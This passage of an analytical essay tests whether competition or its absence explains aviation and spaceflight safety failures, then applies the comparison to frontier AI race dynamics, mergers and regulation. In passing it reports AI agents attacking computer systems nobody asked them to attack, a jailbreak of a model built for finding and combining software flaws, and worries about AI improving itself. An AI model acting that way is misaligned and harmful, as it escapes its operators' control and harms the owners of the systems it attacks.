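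EASA certified the A320neo. It also accepted the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work, so the difference in regulators is a weaker objection to comparing the two aircraft than it seems.

The A320neo contradicts the simple versions of both explanations. It is still consistent with a narrower version of the competition explanation, in which a race is dangerous mainly for a company whose existing product is hard to adapt.

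### The 737 Next Generation

Boeing had already responded to Airbus once by modifying the 737. In July 1992 United Airlines, a large 737 operator, ordered the A320, much as American would order the A320neo 19 years later. In November 1993 Boeing launched the 737 Next Generation, which had new engines and a larger wing, with an order from Southwest. Boeing completed nearly all the design before its merger with McDonnell Douglas closed in August 1997.

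Boeing developed the 737 Next Generation, a derivative aircraft, to compete with the Airbus A320. The simple rivalry claim predicts that it would be dangerous. The lost-competition claim predicts that it would be safer, because there were still three manufacturers, although McDonnell Douglas was fading. The Next Generation has had 11 fatal hull losses in about 140 million departures, or 0.08 per million, compared with 0.07 per million for the original A320 family. This suggests that the two aircraft are about equally safe.

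Boeing also developed the 737 Next Generation faster than the MAX, taking four years from launch to certification rather than five and a half. Certification had become more demanding by the time of the MAX, but it is hard to argue that the MAX was dangerous simply because Boeing had too little time overall. Pressure at particular moments, such as when Boeing expanded MCAS late in development, is a more likely cause.

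One Next Generation accident closely resembles the MAX crashes. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a reading of minus 8 feet. The right altimeter was working, but the automatic throttle used the left one and reduced the engines to idle, as it would for a landing. The crew noticed too late that the aircraft was slowing down, and nine people died. The Dutch Safety Board found that Boeing had known for years about altimeter faults affecting the throttle but had not considered them a safety problem, because it expected pilots to notice and take over.

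So Boeing was already relying on a single sensor, with the pilot as the back-up, in an aircraft it designed before the merger. This counts against blaming managers from McDonnell Douglas for the same design in MCAS, but it does not explain why Boeing kept MCAS out of the manuals.

### The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and the Lockheed TriStar

In early 1968 McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed launched three-engined wide-bodies of similar size within weeks of each other. Boeing was building the larger 747, and several European companies also made jets. If having several competitors makes manufacturers careful, aircraft from this period should have been carefully made.

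The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, which left more room in the hold but meant that only the latches kept air pressure from pushing them open in flight. If the electric motors that drove the latches stopped before closing them fully, a baggage handler could still force the outside handle shut, and the warning light in the cockpit would go out. If a door then blew off, air would rush out of the hold, and the pressure in the cabin above would break the floor that the control cables ran through. During a ground test in 1970, a door burst open and part of the floor collapsed.

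On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came open over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the controls. The pilots landed the plane and nobody died. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and vents in the floor. The head of the FAA agreed with the president of McDonnell Douglas's airliner division that the company would fix the door through its own service bulletins, without a legally binding order. Later that month Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, which built the fuselage, wrote in a memo that more doors would come open and that he expected this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not send the memo to McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared Convair would have to pay for a redesign.

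On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died, the same number as in the two MAX crashes combined. Factory records wrongly showed that the manufacturer had modified the door's lock.

This case fits the rivalry explanation and is a serious problem for the lost-competition explanation, especially its claim about regulators. The FAA oversaw three American makers of large airliners in 1972, yet it let one of them handle a known danger informally. A domestic monopoly is therefore not needed to explain why the agency deferred to Boeing in 2018.

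But Lockheed was in the same race, and its TriStar had no comparable failure. Apart from a bombing, airlines lost three TriStars in fatal accidents, none of which resulted from a known defect that Lockheed had left uncorrected. The TriStar entered service in April 1972, eight months after the DC-10, because its engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt. So the company that was ahead built the more dangerous aircraft, which is some evidence against blaming the MAX on Boeing's need to catch up with Airbus. Perhaps the delay gave Lockheed time to find mistakes.

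The DC-10 had 12 fatal hull losses, or 1.28 per million departures, but the cargo door caused only one of them, so the overall record is a poor measure of the door's safety. The Airbus A300, which entered service in 1974, had a rate of 0.63, but with only four fatal accidents, chance could account for much of the difference.

The safety records of McDonnell Douglas's later aircraft also vary too much to show a consistent company habit. The MD-11, a development of the DC-10, has had 1.86 fatal hull losses per million departures, a higher rate than any type introduced since, though it has mostly carried freight, and freight flights are riskier. The 717, which McDonnell Douglas designed as the MD-95, has had no hull losses.

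### The Boeing 787

Boeing launched the 787 in 2004, after the merger, when it shared a duopoly with Airbus and Airbus had recently begun to outsell it. Rivalry and lost competition would both predict problems under these conditions, so the 787 can't show which explanation is right. But because the 787 was an entirely new design, it can test the narrower idea that the MAX's trouble came from modifying an old one.

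On 7 January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, and the FAA grounded the model. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the actual rate was at least 200 times the estimate. In 2014 the NTSB concluded that the Boston fire started with a short circuit inside one battery cell and spread to others. It faulted Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this flaw in the design.

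With the 787's batteries, as with MCAS, Boeing underestimated a failure and the FAA accepted its analysis. This time, Boeing was not preserving an old airframe and had made no promise about simulator training. The main confounder is that large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners, so even an excellent manufacturer might have misjudged them.

Nobody died in the battery incidents, and Boeing's tables list no hull losses for the 787. The tables omit Air India flight 171, which lost thrust after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025 and killed 260 people. Both manufacturers leave the crash out of their statistics because investigators have not classified its cause. The Indian government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the final report needed two or three more weeks (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*). The 787 had made about five million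 flights by the time of the crash, so including it would give a rate of roughly 0.2 hull losses per million flights. The crash should not be counted for or against Boeing's management until its cause is known.

### Starliner and Crew Dragon

Boeing had a strong American competitor in spacecraft, which allows a comparison. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing a $4.2 billion contract and SpaceX a $2.6 billion contract to develop capsules that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The contracts had fixed prices, so each company had to pay for most of its own overruns. Boeing's overruns had passed $2 billion by 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

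SpaceX's Crew Dragon exploded in a ground test in April 2019, with nobody aboard. SpaceX changed the design and launched its first astronauts in May 2020. The capsule has since made about 20 crewed flights without a death, but that is too few to show that it meets NASA's requirement of no more than one lost crew in 270 flights. By the same rule as for the A320neo, the record is compatible with a risk as high as 15 percent per flight.

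Boeing's Starliner failed to reach the International Space Station on its first uncrewed orbital test in December 2019. A joint review by NASA and Boeing examined two software errors and a loss of communications, and found organisational problems in Boeing's work. On the first crewed flight, in June 2024, helium leaked and five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, so the crew temporarily lost full control of it. NASA brought Starliner home empty, and another thruster failed on the way down. The two astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon after 286 days in space. Reviewers also found that the system for leaving orbit lacked the back-up NASA required, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026).

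Boeing did badly and SpaceX did well while competing with each other, so neither the claim that racing makes companies careless nor the claim that a competitor makes them careful explains both results. Fixed prices may have hurt Boeing more, since every extra test added to its losses, but SpaceX worked under the same terms with less money.

NASA's part in the failure does not fit either explanation. In a NASA statement in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its goal of having two providers "influence engineering and operational decisions". ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reported that, according to Isaacman, NASA did not immediately declare a serious mishap partly because of pressure to keep Boeing in the programme. Isaacman was not a neutral judge of the two companies, because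 he had flown twice on SpaceX's Crew Dragon as a private astronaut, but the investigators had finished their report before he took office.

A customer that wants competition can therefore become too lenient with the weaker competitor. NASA still wants a second supplier, partly because SpaceX intends to retire Crew Dragon. According to *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (Dodson, 2026), NASA plans an uncrewed Starliner flight in December 2026 or January 2027 and a crewed one in mid-2028, and is adding further crew missions. Having two suppliers also clearly helped in 2024, when the astronauts had another American capsule to come home in. They would have had that spare even if competition had made neither company more careful.

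The comparison has two large confounders. SpaceX had been flying cargo capsules to the station since 2012, while Boeing was starting with a new vehicle. NASA also watched SpaceX's software more closely because the company's methods were unfamiliar. A NASA manager acknowledged in 2020 that the agency had paid too little attention to Boeing's software.

### Where the simple claims fail

| Programme | Competition during design | Rivalry claim predicts | Lost-competition claim predicts | Outcome | Main confounder |
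|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320neo | Duopoly | Danger | Danger | No crash caused by the aircraft in about 25 million flights | Easier to re-engine |
| 737 Next Generation | Three makers; answer to the A320 | Danger | Safety | 0.08 fatal hull losses per million flights | Third maker already weak |
| DC-10 | Race with Lockheed; several makers | Danger | Safety | Known door fault killed 346 | Older technology and rules |
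| TriStar | Race with McDonnell Douglas; several makers | Danger | Safety | No comparable failure | Delay gave it more time |
| 787 | Duopoly | Danger | Danger | Grounded after two battery failures, no deaths | New battery technology |
| Starliner | Two suppliers, fixed prices | Danger | Safety | Thrusters failed with crew aboard | Less scrutiny by NASA |
| Crew Dragon | Two suppliers, fixed prices | Danger | Safety | No deaths in about 20 crewed flights | Earlier cargo flights |

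The two claims make different predictions in five of the seven cases. The lost-competition claim is right about the Next Generation, the TriStar and Crew Dragon, and the rivalry claim is right about the DC-10 and Starliner. This three-to-two split is no better than guessing, and choosing different programmes could reverse it.

Comparing companies that faced the same competition is more informative than counting the cases that support each explanation. McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed competed in the same market, as did Boeing and SpaceX, but in each pair one company did much worse. How a company is run and what it starts with must therefore matter a great deal, however many competitors it has. That favours explanations specific to Boeing, since the 787, the MAX and Starliner all had failures that Boeing should have anticipated. But these programmes are famous because they went wrong, and the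 altimeter accident shows that at least one of the habits involved predates the merger.

Outside supervision was weak in all four troubled programmes. The FAA trusted McDonnell Douglas to fix the DC-10's cargo door, and later accepted Boeing's analysis of the 787's batteries and of MCAS on the 737 MAX. NASA launched astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule without understanding it well enough. The four programmes faced very different levels of competition.

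### Hunt's study of automation

For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 study published by the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt interviewed people in aviation to find out whether competition was leading companies to adopt AI before it was safe. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt found little evidence of a "race to the bottom", in which companies lower their standards to keep up with each other, and if anything saw a gentle race towards higher standards. Companies were using AI for tasks such as predicting maintenance and planning routes, and keeping it away from flight controls. Military aviation was even more cautious.

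Gupta's summary presents the MAX as a warning that supports this caution, because the crashes showed companies how much they could lose in fines, contracts and reputation from an error. That was a natural conclusion in 2020, when the fleet was grounded and customers were cancelling orders. It looks weaker now that Boeing has a record backlog and no conviction, although the cost of the grounding remains a strong deterrent.

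The study is also a limited test of the rivalry explanation, because regulators had no established way to approve AI for flight controls, and companies could not have rushed it into service even if they had wanted to. MCAS was conventional software. Boeing got it approved by describing it as an addition to an old system, and caution about new automation does little good if a company can avoid calling its software new.

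Hunt describes an industry custom against competing on safety in advertisements, which is also a problem for the lost-competition reading. Airbus once ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, and withdrew it after airlines objected. The industry discourages such claims because a crash frightens passengers away from every airline. This custom makes it easier for manufacturers to share what they learn from accidents, but it also makes it hard for a manufacturer to win customers by having a safer aircraft.

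## If rivalry was the cause: the case for fewer AI developers

Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general AI models, compete for customers and investors much as Boeing and Airbus compete for airlines. If competition with Airbus caused the unsafe decisions on the MAX, similar pressure might lead AI developers to release dangerous AI, and the world might be safer with fewer developers.

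### The MAX as a warning about AI

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use the MAX as an example of how a corporate race can end in disaster. In their account, Boeing hurried to match Airbus with a more fuel-efficient aircraft, and the rivalry and time pressure led to MCAS. They blame the crashes on "inadequate testing and pilot training". They also cite the Ford Pinto and the Bhopal disaster. Ford, facing more competition from imported cars, planned the Pinto in only 25 months and put the fuel tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Union Carbide cut maintenance and training at its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, as profits fell, and a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands of people.

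They conclude from these cases that an AI developer that follows strict safety procedures will fall behind less scrupulous ones, so even companies that want to take care will have to speed up to survive. They quote an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later.

The MAX supports part of this argument. Competition explains the new engines and the training promise much better than it explains the single sensor, and Airbus built a safe aircraft in the same race. All three examples are disasters, so they can't show how often a race ends in one.

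A narrower lesson applies to AI more easily. Boeing made a commercial promise before it knew what it was building, and its employees then protected the promise. An AI developer that promised customers a release date before testing its model would put its staff in a similar position.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI to reduce the risks of a race. They don't propose merging AI companies.

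### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the argument for fewer developers. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

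Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 1, the gap between the best and worst possible teams equals the advantage a team gets by abandoning every precaution. If μ is 5, the gap is five times that advantage.

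Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally safe rival, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

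se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

If μ = 1 and e = 0.5, five teams would each choose a safety level of s = 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the risk of disaster would be 60 percent. The risk would be 50 percent with four teams and 33 percent with three. Two teams would both choose complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

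The result also depends on what the teams know about one another. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity still at 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ | Risk with two teams, percent | Risk with five teams, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 56 | 72 |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42 | 67 |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0 | 0 |
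| Only its own capability | 5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 10 | 22 |

Having two teams instead of five lowers the risk in four of the six cases. It raises the risk when skill matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then have no need to take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

When every team's capability is public, the best team only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity toward its rivals (e), capped at 1, so it takes the most risk when the runner-up is close behind and hated.

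Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. However, their model assumes that only the winner's AI matters and that every team knows what it gives up when it cuts safety. Neither assumption held for Boeing. Boeing and Airbus both sold thousands of aircraft, and the engineers who underrated the danger of an MCAS failure did not think they were trading safety for speed. A single winner is more plausible in AI, because a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might get far ahead of the others.

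The formula applies only to two or more teams. A sole team has nobody to beat, so in the model it would take every precaution. A real monopolist can have other reasons to hurry. Boeing had such reasons at Renton in 2018, when it already had more orders than it could fill.

### One responsible developer or a joint project

Economists have reasons to expect few frontier developers even without mergers. Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that training a leading AI model is very expensive, while running it for one more customer is cheap. A large developer therefore has lower average costs than a small one, which pushes the market towards monopoly.

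They set out the safety argument for letting that happen. Competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research and to build dangerous capabilities before society can prepare for them. A single responsible developer would then be preferable to "breakneck competition", because governments would have more time to understand and regulate the technology. A few developers are also easier to monitor than many. A developer without rivals loses no sales by being late, which bears on the earlier condition for when safety is profitable.

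The argument depends heavily on the word "responsible". Vipra and Korinek observe that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, had said they wanted to put safety first, but that the profit motive could work against that aim. They also suggest that concentration might make AI more dangerous, because monopoly profits would let a developer buy more computing power and hire more researchers. It might then build powerful models sooner than a group of smaller competitors could. If more powerful models are riskier, that would offset some of the benefit of ending the race.

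For these reasons Vipra and Korinek do not recommend creating a monopoly. They want governments to keep the market open to new developers while holding the leading ones to high safety standards, as they do with public utilities.

Others have proposed a joint project, a single programme that would take over frontier AI development from competing developers. The proposals differ in who would take part and what they would be trying to achieve:

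- OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it, if that project shared its values, cared about safety and was close to building AI that could outperform people at most valuable work.
- In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.
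- In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build highly capable AI before China does.

The commission's plan would concentrate development to win a race. It could end competition among American companies, but it should worry anyone who blames the MAX on rivalry with a foreign manufacturer. The consortium would also try to end the race between countries. OpenAI's promise could do something similar on a smaller scale, but OpenAI itself would decide whether another project deserved its help.

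### Competitive pressure on AI safety today

The best evidence that rivalry with Airbus was to blame for the MAX crashes comes from documents in which Boeing employees connected MCAS to the company's promise about pilot training. There is less public evidence of this kind about AI, but developers have made competition a factor in their safety policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a similar clause. The reasoning is that once a rival has created a danger, one company's restraint does little to reduce it. But if every developer keeps such a clause, one careless release allows all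 of them to relax their requirements. Teams in the race model behave in much the same way, although these companies said in advance what they might do.

Some evidence also suggests that testing has become shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety, compared with months in the past. The newspaper linked this to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the number of days alone whether the tests got worse.

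In a more recent case, Anthropic kept evidence about its AI progress from the public. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential data but kept the right to remove it from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

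As in the MAX case, a company with competitors limited what outsiders could learn about a safety question. But Boeing didn't tell the FAA how powerful MCAS had become, whereas Anthropic showed METR the evidence and let it disclose that there were redactions. METR could also publish its main conclusions about risk.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy may be a good one. If the redacted material would help other companies build powerful AI faster, publishing it could make the race more dangerous. In the race model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. But secrecy means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on matters where experts disagree. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that the models had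 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and competition made it harder for anyone else to check who was right.

Heads of AI companies now say that competition is a problem. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI worse. He also worried about AI's growing ability to build its successors, and about a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused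 the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

These statements are weaker evidence than an internal document would be, because a leading developer could benefit if all developers slowed down together. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Still, Boeing's executives never said publicly that competition with Airbus was making their aircraft less safe.

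Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He wrote that other companies then became much more interested in those practices. Aircraft manufacturers have few such opportunities because their industry discourages them from advertising safety. But Amodei acknowledged that a company has the most influence on others when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

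### The competitor abroad

The most serious objection to merging American AI developers comes from the MAX case. The 1997 merger removed Boeing's last American rival but not Airbus, whose A320neo later put Boeing under the competitive pressure that some blame for the crashes.

A merger of American AI developers would leave Chinese ones in a similar position to Airbus. The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

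Another comparison made the two countries look even closer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it 55, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi also cost half as much as Opus 5.5. Both comparisons cover only models that customers can use. As Raschka noted, developers may have had stronger models in private, so the true gap could be wider.

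Open-weight models already affect the American companies' business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote that competition for customers had spread beyond an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". A merger of those two companies would remove far more competition than Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas did, because McDonnell Douglas was in decline and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is. The merged company could still lose customers to cheap Chinese models.

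The race model can illustrate how much such a merger might reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose five companies, with μ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, became two national projects, and enmity rose to 1 because each project came to regard the other's success as no better than a disaster. If nobody knew anyone's capability, the risk would fall only from 60 to 50 percent. If everyone's capability were public, it would stay at about 67 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but having fewer competitors may not be much safer if the remaining ones are more hostile.

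A better argument for a national merger is that it could increase the leader's lead. The nearest competitor of a leading American company may now be another American company, and after a merger the nearest one would be further behind. In the version of the model where everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so if a merger tripled the lead and doubled enmity, the leader's safety would rise by half. A merged developer could also extend its lead by pooling chips and researchers.

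But the merged developer would have to use that lead for safety. With a competitor three months behind, it could not delay a model for long without being overtaken, and it might prefer to use the extra resources to go faster. China could also speed up in response to the merger. Even Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, rejected a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The government would probably make the same argument to an executive running a single American project.

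### An international project or common rules

An international project that included China would remove this pressure, at least in principle, because nobody would be left to race against. But it would be much harder to create than a company merger. Each government would have to be confident that the others were not running secret projects, and the more powerful the technology became, the more a country could gain by cheating. Amodei proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and named checking compliance as a challenge. Cooperation between the United States and China has so far been modest. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

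Common rules would let developers keep competing while limiting how much safety they could give up. If a law in the race model made every team choose s = 0.8, the risk would be 20 percent no matter how many teams there were, and the most capable team would win. Aviation already works partly this way. Boeing and Airbus compete for the same airlines, but both have to satisfy American and European regulators, and neither can win an order by skipping certification.

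In November 2026, Amodei proposed that American law require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He also wanted limits on how fast companies could let AI improve itself and on the overall pace of development. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, but a law would matter more because a company that slows down alone can lose customers to rivals that don't. Companies also can't simply agree to slow down together. Amodei described some kinds of coordination as "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

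The MAX also shows how rules can fail. An AI developer could describe a major new capability as a minor update, much as Boeing's employees presented MCAS as part of an older system. Evaluators working inside the company would be more likely to notice this if the company did not choose them, pay them or control what they could report.

Who writes the rules matters too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the head of the leading company set the pace for everyone. He pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. A limit on the pace of development could protect the leader from competitors, so governments would need independent advice on where to set it.

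Rules that bound only American developers would leave Chinese competition in place, as an American merger would. Congress would probably face pressure to relax them whenever a Chinese model came close to matching American ones, as it relaxed the deadline for crew alerts when Boeing threatened to cancel the 737-10. But such rules could stop American companies from cutting safety to beat one another, which is most of what a merger could achieve if rivalry was the cause. They also would not require anyone to decide which company should survive.

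## If lost competition was the cause: the case against a single AI developer

If Boeing went wrong because it had too little competition, merging AI developers could repeat the mistake. Lina Khan drew a similar lesson for large technology companies in a March 2024 speech.

### The national-champion argument

Mintz's *FTC Chair Khan* reports Khan's argument that relying on a single national champion makes an economy brittle, because one failure can cause shortages of goods such as baby formula and IV bags. She added that monopolies may deliver small improvements, but breakthroughs have historically come from outsiders. Her main evidence was the American lawsuits against IBM and AT&T. She credited such cases with making room for the personal computer and eventually for generative AI. Japan and Europe, she said, protected national champions that fell behind.

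Most of that concerns innovation. Boeing was her example of a champion whose products got worse. ITIF reports that she also thought foreign governments could use the company to influence Washington. While it was buying McDonnell Douglas, Boeing held a board meeting in Beijing and then lobbied Congress to end the yearly review of China's trading rights. ITIF answered that the United States does not set its security policy to help exporters.

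Lexington Institute's *Lina Khan’s “National Champions” Canard* called Khan's campaign "fundamentally misleading". ITIF's reply, that Boeing was competing with Airbus throughout, is stronger. A merged American AI developer could likewise argue that it still had competition as long as it had strong Chinese competitors, but a worldwide joint project, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium, could not, because it would have no competitors.

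ITIF also distinguishes Boeing from Airbus and China's COMAC. Boeing is a national champion only because no other American company makes large airliners, while Airbus and COMAC have governments that set out to support them. A joint AI project would be more like COMAC, so if weak competition did harm Boeing, it could do more harm there, though not every part of Boeing's story applies equally well to AI.

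### Customers with nowhere to go

Most airlines that had ordered the MAX could not get an Airbus soon, so they waited. AI customers can switch more easily today, because several developers sell models of similar quality and a buyer does not have to wait years for one. But switching still takes work, and Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that people were already building businesses on one developer's models and might struggle to move. After a merger, they might have no other developer to switch to, and the merged developer would have less reason to spend money on quality.

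Vipra and Korinek also warn that an error in a model can spread to everything other companies build on it. When regulators grounded the MAX, airlines could still fly Airbuses and older 737s. If a sole developer's model had a serious flaw, its customers might have to keep using it or do without. They could perhaps go back to an earlier version, but that version might have the same flaw.

Customers do less to prevent the worst dangers of AI. A bank will notice if a model gives its clients wrong answers, but not if the same model helps a stranger design a biological weapon, whose victims may never have bought anything from the developer. Customers' freedom to leave would not protect people much from such risks, even in a competitive market. Vipra and Korinek see a possible benefit in monopoly. A monopolist tends to charge more and sell less, which could be good for society if AI harms people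 who do not use it.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The US government has already forced a leading AI developer to withdraw its best models. Anthropic had offered its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into attacks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards.

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable and found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At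 least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. The letter did not formally ban the models, but it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

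In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

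### Would a government stop its only developer?

Officials acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon, whereas the FAA let the MAX fly for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. But stopping Anthropic was fairly easy. Fable had been on sale for three days, so probably few organisations depended on it. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and customers could also buy from OpenAI or Google.

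A sole developer's model would be much harder to withdraw after a year, once hospitals, banks and the armed forces had built their work around it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes a similar problem with credit-rating agencies. So many financial rules relied on the agencies' ratings that regulators could not credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval, even after bad ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

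A government can act against a company it depends on. Boeing was the United States' only manufacturer of large airliners, yet the government grounded the MAX for 20 months. It did so only after a second crash. A government would probably also stop a sole AI developer after a disaster, or delay a model that nobody relied on yet. It would be less likely to withdraw a widely used model because of a warning.

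Having several developers has a drawback here too. Anthropic maintained that people could achieve the same thing with other available models. If so, the order did little good, because an attacker could use a competitor's model. An official, however, told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos. An order to a sole developer would be harder to give but more effective, though it would not cover foreign and open-weight models.

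The June order is also a poor example of how to stop a developer. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Commerce Department did not consult other agencies through a formal review, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress it did not have to. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's findings, thought the response was out of proportion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department often uses such private letters to restrict chip exports to China, but had never used one so broadly. The article found no clear reason for singling out Anthropic.

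The administration was already in a dispute with the company over military uses of AI. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, denied that the dispute had anything to do with the order. If he was wrong, the episode is even weaker evidence about a joint project, because a government is unlikely to be as hostile to a project it sponsors.

### Whose habits would survive a merger

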